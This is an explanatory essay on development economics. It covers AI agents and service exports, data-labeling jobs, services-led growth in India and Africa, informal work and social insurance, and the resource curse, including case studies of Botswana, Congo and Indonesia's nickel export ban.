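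The result depends on the assumption that wages are already at the lowest level people will accept, so displaced accountants stop working. If wages could fall further, the accountants would take other jobs at lower pay, exporters would lower their prices and sell more, and total production would rise.

AI agents also make local services cheaper, so people can sometimes buy more even when their money income falls. Levy Yeyati therefore separately calculates how much cheaper than a worker an agent must be before the country's real output rises. With Brazilian figures and no AI use at the start, an agent in local services must cost less than about 15 percent of what the worker cost. In tradables the threshold is higher, at about 66 percent, because exporters with lower costs sell more abroad.

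The supplier's bargaining power therefore matters a great deal. Say a worker does a task for $10 and an agent can do it for $1. If the supplier and the buyer split the $9 saving equally, the buyer pays $5.50. An exporter that pays this price adds to national production, while a local accounting firm that pays it saves the same amount but makes the country as a whole poorer.

The AI supplier may gain bargaining power over time. If firms stop using local accountants, fewer people learn the job, and a firm that wants to drop its AI supplier finds it harder to hire accountants instead. The supplier can then raise its price at renewal, unless the firm can easily switch to a rival.

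These calculations use Brazilian and Mexican accounts from 2014, and Levy Yeyati presents them as scenarios, not as measurements of how much work agents have taken over. The wage floor is also a doubtful assumption for most people in low-income countries, who can't afford to turn down work and would end up selling vegetables or phone credit. It is more plausible for graduates whose families can support them while they wait for an office job, which is the kind of work agents do best. For low-income countries, the model is most useful as a warning that using AI domestically increases the need for exports.

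### Labeling data for AI companies

AI has created a new service export. Companies pay people to outline pedestrians in photographs, transcribe speech, mark abusive text and rank a chatbot's answers, and developers train their models on the results. Much of this work needs only a computer, an internet connection and basic literacy in the right language, so it looked like the closest digital equivalent to factory work such as wig making. Bjurman Bergman and Wang list Kenya and the Philippines among the main suppliers of data processing, a wider category that includes this work.

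The pay is low by rich-country standards but not by local ones. In 2021 and 2022, the outsourcing company Sama paid workers in Nairobi about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax to label text for OpenAI, some of it describing sexual abuse and violence. A full-time worker would have earned about $210 to $320 a month. Even the lower figure is about eight times the basic pay at Ethiopia's Hawassa park, though Nairobi is more expensive to live in. Several workers said the material had traumatized them.

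The work can also disappear very quickly. Sama ended its contract with OpenAI months early. In March 2024, Remotasks, a labeling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped operating in Kenya with very little notice. A labeling platform can leave a country just by changing where workers can log in, while a garment brand has to find another factory with machines and trained workers.

AI developers have been moving toward better-educated labelers. Current models can do many simple labeling tasks, and developers now want people who can find a mistake in a legal argument or a medical diagnosis. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 general labelers and said it would increase its number of specialists tenfold. Some platforms pay doctors, lawyers and scientists more for an hour than a Kenyan labeler earned in a week. A Ugandan doctor could benefit from this work, but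 it would take her away from her patients, and it doesn't help people who finished only primary school.

Data labeling has brought poor countries some foreign currency and jobs, but neither has been dependable. The work also teaches little, because the developer keeps the labeled data and workers rarely find out what it was for.

### Could a low-income country start now?

Very few low-income countries have replaced goods exports with service exports so far. The 44 least developed countries together earned 0.2 percent of the world's digital service exports in 2023, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang. That is about $8.5 billion, less than a third of what the Philippines alone earned. They attribute the small share to unreliable power, slow internet, a lack of computers and skills, and in some places war. Low wages can't make up for these problems, because a call center that loses its connection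 for two hours a day can't keep a foreign bank as a client.

A shortage of graduates seriously limits the services a low-income country can export, but it can still export some. Only about one in ten young people in low-income countries goes on to higher education, which rules out anything like India's software industry. But a call center needs only a few thousand people who speak a foreign language well, and even a very poor country can usually find that many in its capital. Madagascar, one of the world's poorest countries, already has French-speaking call centers and data-labeling firms.

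The Philippines earns about $16,000 in exports per worker in the industry. If Malawi, where English is also an official language, created 10,000 such jobs and earned as much from each, it would bring in $160 million a year. That would be a large gain for a country that exports only about $1 billion of goods, and it would pay for a lot of fuel and fertilizer. But the jobs would employ only about 0.1 percent of Malawi's workers, and most would go to people who were already better off than average.

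Kenya shows the same imbalance on a larger scale. The World Bank calculates that IT, finance and professional services contributed 19 percent of the country's growth between 2006 and 2019 but only 2 percent of its jobs.

A newcomer would also enter just as clients start comparing its price with that of software. Bjurman Bergman and Wang cite forecasts that Africa's outsourcing industry, which employs about 1.2 million people, could add up to 1.5 million more within five years, mostly in countries such as Egypt, Kenya and South Africa. Those forecasts look optimistic given what has happened to job postings in South Asia. The better prospects are probably in work where clients still want a person to be responsible for the result, such as handling disputed insurance claims or coordinating patients' care. Those jobs generally need more training than answering simple questions about a phone bill.

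It makes sense for a government to welcome a call center, since it needs little more than an office and earns dollars from the first month. Building a national strategy around call centers would be much riskier. Even if Malawi's 10,000 jobs appeared and lasted, nearly everyone else in the country would still make a living by farming or selling things to people nearby.

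## Can services sold at home raise most workers' incomes?

Export factories and call centers employ only a minority of workers in most poor countries. Hanson, Rodrik and Sandhu (2026) argue in *Rethinking Development* that development therefore depends on making everyone else more productive. They project from current trends that about two-thirds of workers in developing countries other than China will be in nontraded jobs that don't require a college education. Rodrik estimates in *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic* (Social Europe) that the share today is about three-quarters, or 1.5 billion of 2 billion workers.

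Those workers include street vendors, cooks, cleaners and subsistence farmers. Many people in the poorest countries still farm, and better services would help them mainly by giving them better jobs to move into or customers in town for their crops.

Rodrik uses Mexico to show that a country can export successfully without helping most of its workers. Mexico's manufactured exports have grown more than tenfold since it joined the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1994, yet its overall productivity has declined.

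### An industrial policy for shops and restaurants

Governments have usually aimed industrial policy at large manufacturers. Hanson and colleagues want to adapt it to the small firms that provide most services, partly by getting large companies to invest in the small ones they deal with. *The Quiet Revolution in Services* (Rodrik, 2026) gives the example of D1 and Ara, two discount grocery chains in Colombia that buy almost everything from local suppliers. The suppliers gain a larger market and improve their packaging, refrigeration and quality control. Rodrik reports that such chains raised formal employment in manufacturing and farming by several percentage points without reducing employment overall. In Brazil, the delivery company iFood also provides 400,000 restaurants with financial services, logistics and market analysis.

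The government could also provide small firms with loans, management training or equipment directly, depending on what holds them back. Hanson and colleagues recommend vocational courses in the last years of secondary school, since most students will go straight to work. The courses would prepare them for jobs in areas such as health care, construction and IT support. In *Servicing Development*, Rodrik and Sandhu (2024) would combine training with help in finding and keeping a job.

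Officials can't know in advance which of these programs will work, so Hanson and colleagues want them to revise programs as they run. For example, if a city trains shopkeepers in bookkeeping and learns that their real problem is spoiled food, it should be free to spend the money on refrigerators instead.

Higher productivity would not automatically raise workers' pay. Rodrik notes that Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse workers in the United States have seen little improvement in wages or conditions, even though both companies became much more productive. He thinks service workers will need competition policy, regulation and a stronger voice at work, as factory workers once did.

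### How India grew without many new factories

India's income per person roughly tripled between 1987 and 2011, while manufacturing's share of jobs hardly changed. In *Growing Like India*, Fan, Peters and Zilibotti (2023) estimate how much of the improvement came from consumer services such as shops, restaurants and local transport. Productivity in these businesses is hard to measure because nobody records the price and quality of every meal or haircut, so Fan and colleagues inferred it from how people spent their money and where they worked.

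People spend a larger share of their income on services as they get richer, so the service sector can grow even if it never becomes more productive. Fan and colleagues used a household spending survey to estimate the strength of this income effect. For each of about 400 districts, they then worked out how productive services must have been to explain the number of people working in them. Their 2023 presentation gives the relationship, which we can write as

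$$s = \omega - \nu\,x^{-\varepsilon}A^{-\omega\varepsilon}$$

Here $s$ is the share of a district's workers in consumer services and $A$ is productivity in those services. $x$ rises with local wages and schooling and falls with the prices of food and manufactured goods. The other letters are positive constants, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the income effect, estimated from the spending survey at about 0.4.

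Suppose 20 percent of a district's workers were in consumer services in 1987 and 30 percent were in 2011. If changes in $x$ alone would have raised the share to 26 percent, the other 4 points come from higher productivity in services, according to the equation.

This inference holds only if people spend a larger share of their income on services when services become more productive. In the earlier refrigerator example, people spent a smaller share on manufactured goods as those goods became cheaper. The share spent on services can rise instead, because people replace home cooking with cheap restaurant meals and spend much of the savings from lower prices on other services.

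Fan and colleagues estimate in a working paper that productivity in consumer services grew by 4.6 percent a year, compared with 3.8 percent in industry and 2.1 percent in agriculture. These averages give more weight to districts where people spent more. In the median district, service productivity grew by only 2.6 percent a year.

Fan and colleagues valued the gains by calculating the share of 2011 income people would have given up to avoid returning to the service productivity of 1987. The average was about a quarter, revised to about 21 percent in the 2023 presentation. All of India's growth since 1987 was worth 64 percent on the same measure, so services account for roughly a third of the improvement in living standards.

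Richer people and city dwellers gained the most, according to the working paper's estimates. The second column of figures includes construction in industry instead of consumer services.

| Value of service productivity growth, as a share of 2011 income | Construction counted as a service | Construction counted as industry |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 24.7% | 15.3% |
| Household at the 10th percentile of income | 13.7% | 3.0% |
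| Median household | 14.7% | 4.6% |
| Household at the 90th percentile of income | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| Most rural fifth of districts | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Most urban fifth of districts | 41.1% | 34.0% |

Poor and rural households therefore gained mostly from construction. Better shops and restaurants did little for them, which is discouraging for low-income countries where most people live in the countryside.

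It is also hard to judge from the estimates whether service jobs improved. In the main model, a worker with given skills earns the same in any industry, so a waiter doesn't gain more than an equally skilled farmhand when restaurants become more productive. Fan and colleagues don't try to explain why productivity rose, so a government can't tell from their results how to repeat the increase.

The evidence from Africa is mixed. Miao summarizes research by Peters and Zilibotti on fast-growing economies in East and West Africa, where about 15 percent of all workers shifted into services and only 3 percent into manufacturing. Peters and Zilibotti again use spending patterns to infer strong productivity growth in consumer services, with larger gains for urban and wealthier households. But Gollin, McMillan and colleagues (2026), in *Taking Stock of Africa's Economic Transformation*, describe productivity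 growth within African services as modest, and *The recent growth boom in developing economies* finds it weak and sometimes negative in many countries. Official figures can miss improvements in quality, while estimates from spending patterns depend on a model. Until the two kinds of evidence agree, it's risky to assume that African services are already repeating India's growth.

### Can a haircut get more productive?

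In the 1960s, the American economist William Baumol argued that labor-intensive services hold back growth because their productivity rises slowly. Suppose an economy produces only shirts and haircuts, in equal numbers, with half its workers on each. Productivity in shirt factories doubles every 20 years, but a haircut always takes the same time. If people keep buying one haircut for every shirt, two-thirds of workers must be cutting hair after 20 years and four-fifths after 40. Output per worker rises by 33 percent in the first 20 years, 20 percent in the next 20 and 11 percent in the 20 after that, because a shrinking share of workers is in the factories.

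Rodrik replies that many services no longer fit this description. Between 2000 and 2024, output per worker in the United States grew by 3 percent a year in restaurants, 2.9 percent in retail and 4.4 percent in wholesale trade, but only 0.2 percent in manufacturing. Companies used digital technology and better organization to expand into markets that small, less efficient firms had served. In *The real choice confronting developing countries*, Venkatesan (2026) expects AI to help even street vendors predict what customers will buy.

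These figures suggest that Baumol's argument doesn't hold for shops and restaurants, though it may still hold for haircuts or child care. They also raise the worry, expressed in a Gulf Times commentary, that new technology may displace service workers. If a supermarket with 20 employees replaces 60 stallholders, output per worker triples but 40 people need other work. In India, service employment grew along with productivity. Fan and colleagues estimate that consumer services' share of employment rose by 14 percentage points, and would have risen by only 7 without the productivity growth. Displaced stallholders might have more trouble finding work in a country where incomes are growing more slowly.

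### Do small businesses grow when they get help?

Some training programs have raised small firms' profits. In *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs* (2021), David McKenzie and Susana Puerto studied about 3,500 businesses run by women in 157 rural Kenyan markets. They randomly chose which markets would get training, then which women there would receive it. Three years later, trained women had about 18 percent higher sales and 15 percent higher profits than similar women in markets without training. Their untrained neighbors did not appear to lose business. The markets seem to have attracted more customers, probably because trained owners offered new products and better service. Some of them may have come from other markets, though.

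What a business course teaches can affect how much it raises profits. *Teaching Personal Initiative Beats Traditional Training in Boosting Small Business in West Africa* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in Togo that randomly divided 1,500 small businesses into three equal groups. One group took a standard course on subjects such as accounting and marketing. Another took a course based on psychology, in which owners practiced looking for opportunities, setting goals and planning for setbacks. The third received no training. Over about two years, the psychology course raised profits by 30 percent. The estimated gain from the standard course was 11 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

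Most training programs raise profits by less than the Togolese psychology course did. In a 2021 review of trials of such programs, McKenzie estimated an average gain of about 10 percent. That is worthwhile for a cheap course, but the gain happens only once, and an economy growing at 7 percent a year grows by as much in under 18 months.

An essay from the Center for Global Development is more pessimistic, concluding that decades of training and other support for tiny firms have achieved little at scale. It draws on the economists Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer, who argue that informal firms stay small because they are unproductive and their owners have little education. Such firms rarely register even when registration becomes cheaper. La Porta and Shleifer found that roughly nine in ten registered firms had been registered from the start, so successful companies seldom start out informal.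 On this view, a woman who sells fried dough at a bus stop is unlikely to turn her business into a restaurant chain, but she might earn more as a chain's employee.

The trials don't refute this view, because a stall can earn 15 percent more without becoming a larger business. They suggest that training is a good way to reduce poverty among people who will remain self-employed. Creating many better jobs probably depends more on well-run companies that can hire workers.

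### Who will buy the extra services?

Even well-run service companies can't grow much if their customers are poor. Rodrik himself once made this objection in *Can services drive developing country growth?* (2014). Barbers can't export haircuts the way factories export shirts. If a town's barbers learn to work twice as fast, they have to cut their prices to attract more customers, and may end up earning less. Productivity has to rise in many local businesses at once, so that barbers can afford more restaurant meals and cooks can afford more haircuts. Rodrik thought this would require slow improvements in education and institutions across the economy.

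*From Street Markets to Shopping Malls* (Schwartzman, 2026) offers a partial answer using data from Brazil. Workers who move from self-employment in services to formal service companies usually earn more, and people with higher incomes buy more from companies such as supermarkets and restaurants, so each move can help create demand for the next. If every 100 workers who moved created enough demand for another 20 to follow, those 20 would draw in 4 more, and so on, until 125 had moved in total.

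Schwartzman estimates that this demand effect increased the impact of better technology on the growth of modern services by 25 percent between 2000 and 2010. The effect was largest in Brazil's poorest regions, where moving to a modern company raised productivity the most. But when taxes, regulations or difficulty finding workers discourage hiring, people stay poor and buy less from modern companies. In the poorest regions, the demand effect doubled the output lost to such obstacles.

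A feedback loop also needs something to start it. In *Do Developing Countries Still Need to Industrialize?*, the blogger Nicholas Decker argues that growth in local services multiplies gains from other industries but can't start economic growth without them. His claim is too strong, because better-run shops make people richer even if nothing else changes, but it is more persuasive for very poor places. Gollin and colleagues warn that extreme poverty can keep services at subsistence level, and even Brazil's poorer regions have much more spending power than rural Malawi. Rodrik now favors services but doesn't expect them to match Korea's growth. In his April 2026 presentation, *Towards a New Growth Model*, he accepts that the "growth ceiling is now lower."

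### What cheaper AI could do to informal work

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models how a fall in the price of imported AI affects formal jobs. In the model, formal companies make tradable goods with workers, ordinary capital and imported AI, while informal workers use only their own labor and sell to people nearby.

Whether services sold at home can raise most workers' incomes depends on how easily AI replaces formal workers, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is low, companies need both AI and workers. For example, a bank's software might help loan officers check applications but be unable to approve loans without them. Cheaper software then lowers the bank's costs, so it makes more loans and hires more officers. When the elasticity is high, the software can approve loans without an officer, and the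 bank needs fewer people. Some of those who lose their jobs turn to informal work.

As more people sell informal services, prices fall. If $C_f$ and $C_i$ are the amounts of formal and informal goods that people consume, the relative price of informal goods in the model is

$$p_i = \left(\frac{1-\omega}{\omega}\cdot\frac{C_f}{C_i}\right)^{1/\eta}$$

where $\omega$ is the weight of formal goods in people's spending and $\eta$ measures how easily people switch between formal and informal goods. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5 and newcomers raise informal output by 10 percent while formal consumption stays the same. The price falls by about 17 percent, so informal sellers together earn 9 percent less than before, and they have to share it among more people.

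The model probably understates the harm to displaced workers because it assumes that all workers belong to one household that shares its income, and that they earn the same wage in formal and informal jobs. Montes-Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't say which workers gain or lose. They also set the model's figures to match a typical Latin American economy, where about half of workers are informal, a lower share than in most low-income countries. Where hardly anyone has a formal job to lose, the greater risk is that companies never create formal jobs.

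### Insurance that doesn't depend on a formal job

Many governments fund pensions and health insurance through payroll contributions, which makes formal hiring more expensive. Suppose a worker would add $100 a month to a shop's income and would accept $85 in pay. If the shop must also contribute 25 percent of her pay, hiring her formally costs about $106, so the owner hires her off the books or not at all. If general taxes funded these benefits instead, the shop could hire her formally and still make a profit.

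The Center for Global Development essay recommends separating insurance from formal employment. Workers could then change jobs or start a business without losing coverage. This would also help people who lose their jobs to AI, and funding for the insurance would not depend on the number of formal jobs.

Several countries have extended social protection beyond formal workers. Brazil's Bolsa Família program pays tax-financed benefits to poor families whether or not anyone has a formal job. Indonesia has extended its contributory system toward universal coverage, and Rwanda, though poor, has achieved nearly universal health insurance through community-based plans. Elsewhere, reforms have often stalled because public-sector unions, formal workers who have already paid contributions and the agencies that run the existing system stand to lose. Informal workers would benefit, but they are much less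 organized.

Low-income countries also have little money for such programs. If national income is $800 per person, 1 percent of it is only $8 per person a year. That could pay for some basic health care, but not for unemployment benefits or pensions that people could live on.

### Local services don't earn dollars

A country that grows by selling services at home still has to pay for imports. Suppose it produces $8 billion of local services and $2 billion of exports a year, and its people spend a fifth of their income on imports. Their income is $10 billion, so they import $2 billion of goods, exactly what their exports pay for.

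Higher productivity then raises the output of local services by half. At the old prices, income is now $14 billion, and people want to buy $2.8 billion of imports. Exports still bring in $2 billion, so the country is short $800 million a year.

The country could borrow the difference for a while. Otherwise, its currency has to lose value until people want only $2 billion of imports again. If they still spend a fifth of their income on imports, the dollar price of local services must fall by a third. People then get 50 percent more restaurant meals and bus rides than before, but the same amount of imported fuel, medicine and machinery.

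The shortage can also limit the services themselves, because buses need fuel and restaurants need refrigerators. Suppose half of the original imports were fuel and equipment for service firms, and these needs grow in proportion to the firms' output. The firms now need $1.5 billion of imports. If they also pay foreign companies $200 million for AI services, only $300 million remains for everything else the country imports, down from $1 billion. Firms would use imports more sparingly as they became more expensive, but some services would still grow less than their productivity allowed.

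A weaker currency can make exports more competitive, as it did in Korea in the 1960s, but a country needs exporters that can respond. Devaluation also makes foreign debt more expensive to repay and raises import prices, according to a Brookings study of services-led growth in Tanzania. Devaluation can even widen the trade deficit at first if people can't do without the imports.

The industries that earn foreign currency don't have to employ most workers. According to figures Gollin and colleagues present, foreign demand supported 10.7 percent of jobs in African countries in 2019, down from 15.5 percent in 2007. Tanzania's gold exports grew almost sixfold between 2010 and 2019, and their share of total exports rose from 6.5 to 20 percent. This helped pay for the imports its growing economy needed, but demand for foreign currency kept exceeding supply, and the country's external finances eventually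 weakened.

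## Can minerals, energy and land pay for development?

Many low-income countries, such as Tanzania, have minerals to export. Many also have good farmland or rivers suited to hydropower. Robots abroad can't replace these resources the way they might replace workers who sew. But mines and power plants employ few people, and countries that depend on resource exports have often grown slowly. Economists call this tendency the resource curse, and they disagree about whether the resources cause it.

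### Four ways resource income can do harm

Dutch disease takes its name from the Netherlands, where manufacturers struggled after the country began exporting natural gas. Suppose a factory in a poor country sells shirts abroad for $3.00 and can't charge more, because the buyer would go elsewhere. Wages come to $0.80 per shirt and other costs to $2.00, which leaves a profit of $0.20. Then a copper mine opens. The government and the mine's employees spend more on buildings, transport and restaurant meals, and the businesses that provide these raise pay by half to attract workers. A restaurant can pass the cost on to its customers. The shirt factory now pays $1.20 per shirt in wages and loses $0.20 on each one. Its workers would have to produce 20 percent more per day for it to break even.

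The same thing happens if the new dollars push up the exchange rate instead of local pay. A large transfer of AI profits from abroad could have this effect too.

Sachs and Warner (1997), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, point out that losing factories does no harm if the workers are just as useful elsewhere. The loss slows growth if factory work spreads skills through the economy, an assumption they admit is somewhat speculative. Herrendorf and colleagues' later findings make it look weaker still. If the assumption holds, a boom can eventually leave a country worse off. For example, if a boom raises GDP by 10 percent at once but cuts annual growth from 3 to 2.5 percent, then after about 20 years GDP will be lower than it would have been without the boom.

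Commodity prices also swing more than other prices. If oil pays for half of a government's budget and the oil price halves, the government loses a quarter of its budget. Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, reports in *Pipe Dreams* (2026) that Angola's government cut its budget by 25 percent after the 2014 oil price crash and left employees and suppliers unpaid for months. External debt rose from 36 to 115 percent of GDP.

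Oil can cause economic trouble before a country sells any, because governments borrow against the income they expect. In *Evidence for a Presource Curse?*, Cust and Mihalyi (2017) compared growth after giant oil and gas discoveries with IMF forecasts. Over the five years after a discovery, growth averaged 0.83 percentage points a year below forecast. The shortfall was 1.35 points in countries with weak political institutions, and there was none in countries with strong ones. Part of the gap arose because the IMF raised its forecasts too much after discoveries, so the gap overstates how much growth slowed.

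Mozambique found large gas fields in 2009 and 2010. The IMF expected growth to average 7.8 percent between 2012 and 2016, but by 2016 it had fallen to 3.3 percent. State-backed companies had meanwhile borrowed about $2 billion, more than half of it in secret, and the government defaulted after the secret loans became public.

Mihalyi and Scurfield (2020), in *How Did Africa's Prospective Petroleum Producers Fall Victim to the Presource Curse?*, reviewed 12 African countries with similar hopes. A third of them never found anything worth extracting. In the others, production took 73 percent longer to begin than expected, and in the six countries with comparable data, revenue was 63 percent below the first forecasts. Suppose a government borrows $1 billion at 8 percent interest and expects oil money in six years. By then it will owe $1.6 billion. With a typical delay, it will owe $2.2 billion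 when the oil money arrives, and revenue will be little more than a third of what it expected.

Resource income can also make a government less accountable. A ruler who lives off a mine doesn't need to tax citizens, so he has less reason to win their consent or help their businesses grow, and he can afford to buy off rivals. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, model how this affects ambitious people, who can either run businesses or spend their time grabbing a share of the resource money. Let $R$ be the total resource rent, $N$ the number of such people, and $\pi$ the profit each makes from business if they all choose it. The quality of institutions, $\lambda$, is the amount of rent a business owner receives for every dollar a full-time grabber gets. Everyone stays in business if

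$$\lambda \ge \frac{R}{R + N\pi}$$

If 100 people could each earn $1 million from business, and resource rent totals $50 million, institutional quality $\lambda$ must be at least one-third to keep everyone in business. If a new mine raises the rent to $100 million, $\lambda$ must be at least one-half. A richer deposit therefore requires better institutions. Below the threshold, some people give up their businesses to chase licenses and contracts, and the remaining businesses lose customers. National income can then fall even though the country has more minerals to sell.

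### Do resources really slow growth?

In the best-known study, Sachs and Warner found that countries with higher exports of farm products, minerals and fuels as a share of GDP in 1970 grew more slowly between 1970 and 1990. Among countries with the same starting income, those with a share 16 percentage points higher grew 1.51 percentage points a year more slowly. Over 20 years, that difference would leave income 26 percent lower. Their smallest estimate, 0.62 points a year, would leave it 12 percent lower. The link remained after they adjusted for openness to trade, investment, the rule of law and changes in export prices.

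Brunnschweiler and Bulte, in *The resource curse revisited and revised*, object that this share measures how much a country depends on resources, not how much it has. Suppose two countries each export $1 billion of copper. One has a GDP of $10 billion, and the other has a GDP of only $2.5 billion because a civil war closed its factories. Copper exports are 10 percent of GDP in the first and 40 percent in the second, so a regression would associate copper with poor economic performance that the war caused. Using World Bank estimates of the value of minerals underground, they found that dependence had no effect on growth and that mineral wealth had a positive effect.

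Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010) argue in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"* that Brunnschweiler and Bulte's solution had its own problems. The World Bank had often estimated mineral wealth by multiplying current resource income by about 18, so this measure can also depend on how well the economy is doing. Brunnschweiler and Bulte had also not adjusted their income figures for inflation. With better data on reserves, van der Ploeg and Poelhekke found neither a resource curse nor a blessing overall. Resource exports seemed to raise growth in stable countries, but they made unstable economies more volatile, which slowed growth.

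Mehlum and colleagues reanalyzed Sachs and Warner's data for 87 countries and found that the curse depended on institutions. In their estimates, the effect of resource exports on growth is

$$-14.34 + 15.40\,q$$

where $q$ is an index of institutional quality from 0 to 1, based on such things as corruption and the risk that the government will seize property. If $q$ is 0.4, extra resource exports worth 10 percent of GDP reduce growth by about 0.8 points a year. The effect disappears when $q$ reaches 0.93. Only 15 of the 87 countries scored that high, including Norway, Canada and Australia. This study relies on the measure of dependence that Brunnschweiler and Bulte criticized, so it may exaggerate the harm.

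*Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) found that about 40 percent of papers report that natural resources have a negative effect on growth, 40 percent no effect and 20 percent a positive one. It concludes that overall support for a resource curse is weak. Another review, *The Paradox of Plenty*, covers 69 studies and finds a mild curse, but only in developing countries. The average across all countries probably understates the risk for the poorest ones, which tend to have weak institutions and few other exports to fall back on when prices drop.

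### Botswana's diamonds and Congo's copper

At independence in 1966, Botswana had 12 kilometers of paved road and 22 university graduates. *An African Success Story* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) reports that its economy then grew by 7.7 percent a year until 1998, faster than any other country's. By then, diamonds made up around 40 percent of its output.

The Democratic Republic of Congo also became independent with only a handful of graduates, and it had copper, cobalt, gold and diamonds. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled from 1965 to 1997, used mineral income to stay in power. In 1973 he seized foreign-owned businesses and gave many to allies. Copper prices collapsed soon afterward, when the government was already deep in debt. The state mining company couldn't afford to maintain its mines, and its copper output fell from over 400,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1980s to under 50,000 by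 1994.

Botswana's government made much better decisions. It obtained half of Debswana, a joint venture with De Beers that mines most of the country's diamonds. Seretse Khama, the first president, transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the state, even though his own tribe stood to gain by keeping them. The government hired officials on merit, budgeted cautiously, and spent heavily on roads, schools and health.

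Botswana was also lucky. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that British rule left traditional limits on chiefs' power largely intact because Britain took little interest in the territory. According to IDEX's *New Era for Nation Built on Diamonds*, the first big discovery, at Orapa, came five months after independence, so Botswana's own government could negotiate the terms. Only a large company could mine the rock that held Botswana's diamonds, whereas anyone with a shovel could dig for many of Congo's. For decades De Beers also restricted world supply, which kept diamond prices steadier than copper prices. Botswana had well under a million people to share the proceeds. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test their explanation statistically. Congo had less favorable conditions, but its export prices and geology did not force Mobutu to seize businesses.

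Botswana still hasn't found a second industry to replace diamonds, and unemployment and inequality stayed high throughout the diamond boom. Diamonds have historically provided about 70 percent of exports and a third of government revenue (Fabricius 2026, *Botswana*). When cheaper laboratory-grown stones and weak Chinese demand brought prices down, the economy shrank by 2.8 percent in 2024 and 0.7 percent in 2025. *Botswana raises growth forecast as diamond market recovers* (Masendu 2026) reports that the government now expects growth of 3.8 percent in 2026 because mines produced more diamonds.

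In response, the government plans to double its stake in De Beers to 30 percent, which would tie it more closely to diamonds. But it has also started a fund with De Beers to invest in other industries. Botswana Daily News (2026) reports that the first installment is 1 billion pula. That is about 0.3 percent of GDP.

### Who keeps the money from critical minerals?

AI data centers need copper for wiring, and electronics and batteries use tantalum, cobalt, lithium and graphite. Several low-income countries have these minerals. Congo mines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt and more copper than any country except Chile. Rwanda exports tantalum, Mozambique and Madagascar have graphite, and Mali recently began mining lithium. Malawi has large undeveloped deposits of graphite and titanium ore.

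Very little of the money companies spend on AI goes to miners, though. One older Microsoft data center used about 27 tonnes of copper for each megawatt of capacity. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would need 27,000 tonnes, worth about $320 million at $12,000 a tonne. If the site costs $40 billion, copper accounts for 0.8 percent of the cost. AI helps raise the price of copper, but power grids, buildings and vehicles matter much more to Congo's earnings.

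The share of a mineral's value that stays in the country depends heavily on taxes and on how companies report their sales. Suppose a tonne of copper sells for $10,000. Running the mine costs $6,000, of which $2,000 goes to local workers and suppliers, and wear on the machinery costs another $1,000. Congo's royalty on copper is 3.5 percent, or $350. A 30 percent tax on the remaining profit of $2,650 brings in $795, so the government receives $1,145. Together with the $2,000 paid to local workers and suppliers, the country keeps $3,145, a little under a third of the price.

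But the company may first sell the copper to its own trading office abroad for $8,000. The royalty then drops to $280 and the profit tax to $216, so the government loses more than half of its revenue from the same tonne of copper. A low-income country could therefore raise much more revenue by hiring a few good tax auditors, without mining more.

Large mines export a lot but employ few people. Mining by hand employs many people, probably well over a million in Congo, but the work is dangerous and badly paid, and the miners have little chance to become more productive.

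### Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports

Many governments want to refine minerals at home to keep more of their value, and Indonesia has tried this on the largest scale. It banned exports of nickel ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020. Under the ban, foreign companies that wanted Indonesia's nickel had to build smelters there. Under Development, a blog on economic growth in poor countries, considers processing that uses local minerals or cheap clean power the most promising way to profit from such resources.

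By the Indonesian government's count, exports of nickel products, including stainless steel, rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022. Indonesia gained less than these figures suggest because Chinese companies control about three-quarters of the refining capacity and take much of the profit, and many smelters received long tax holidays. The extra supply also pushed down the world price of nickel, which hurt Indonesia along with its competitors.

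Indonesia's largest nickel-processing site, at Morowali, employs more than 80,000 people, which is a lot for heavy industry but only about 0.05 percent of the country's labor force. The work is dangerous, and an explosion at a Morowali smelter in December 2023 killed 21 workers. The smelters run mostly on power from coal plants built for them, which pollute the air nearby, and mining has cleared forest and muddied rivers and coastal waters. It is unclear how much local firms have learned, since Chinese companies brought their own technology and many of their own engineers.

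Indonesia had advantages that few countries share. It had the world's largest nickel reserves, so buyers couldn't easily go elsewhere. Its ore contains less than 2 percent nickel, so a foreign smelter had to ship more than 50 tonnes of ore for each tonne of nickel. Smelting in Indonesia avoided most of that freight. Indonesia also had plenty of cheap coal and enough political influence to keep its ban on ore exports after a World Trade Organization panel ruled against it in 2022.

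### African governments try something similar

Zimbabwe, a lower-middle-income country, banned exports of raw lithium ore in 2022. In June 2025 it announced that from 2027 it would also ban exports of lithium concentrate, which is ore with most of the waste rock removed. By then the Chinese company Huayou had invested in a $400 million plant there to process lithium further. Companies will evidently build plants if they have already spent too much on mines to want to leave.

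Malawi's president ordered a ban on raw mineral exports in October 2025. The country has little to bargain with, because its biggest deposits don't yet have mines and its whole electricity system produces less power than one large aluminum smelter uses. Investors who haven't started digging can go to another country. Banning raw exports before the power lines are built is therefore more likely to delay Malawi's mines than to bring refineries.

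Congo tried to raise the price of cobalt, which had fallen to about $10 a pound. It stopped all exports in February 2025, then replaced the ban in October with quotas that allow at most 96,600 tonnes a year, less than half of what it had produced in 2024. By the end of 2025, the price had more than doubled. Selling half as much at twice the price brings in the same revenue and leaves the rest of the cobalt to sell later, so the policy looks successful so far. That might not last, because high prices encourage manufacturers to make batteries without cobalt, which many Chinese electric cars already use, and Indonesia now produces cobalt as a by-product of its nickel.

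### Hosting data centers

A country without useful minerals could offer AI companies land and electricity. Americans increasingly object to having data centers nearby, and *Under Development* reports that opposition blocked or delayed more than 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, in one quarter. Some of that investment could move abroad.

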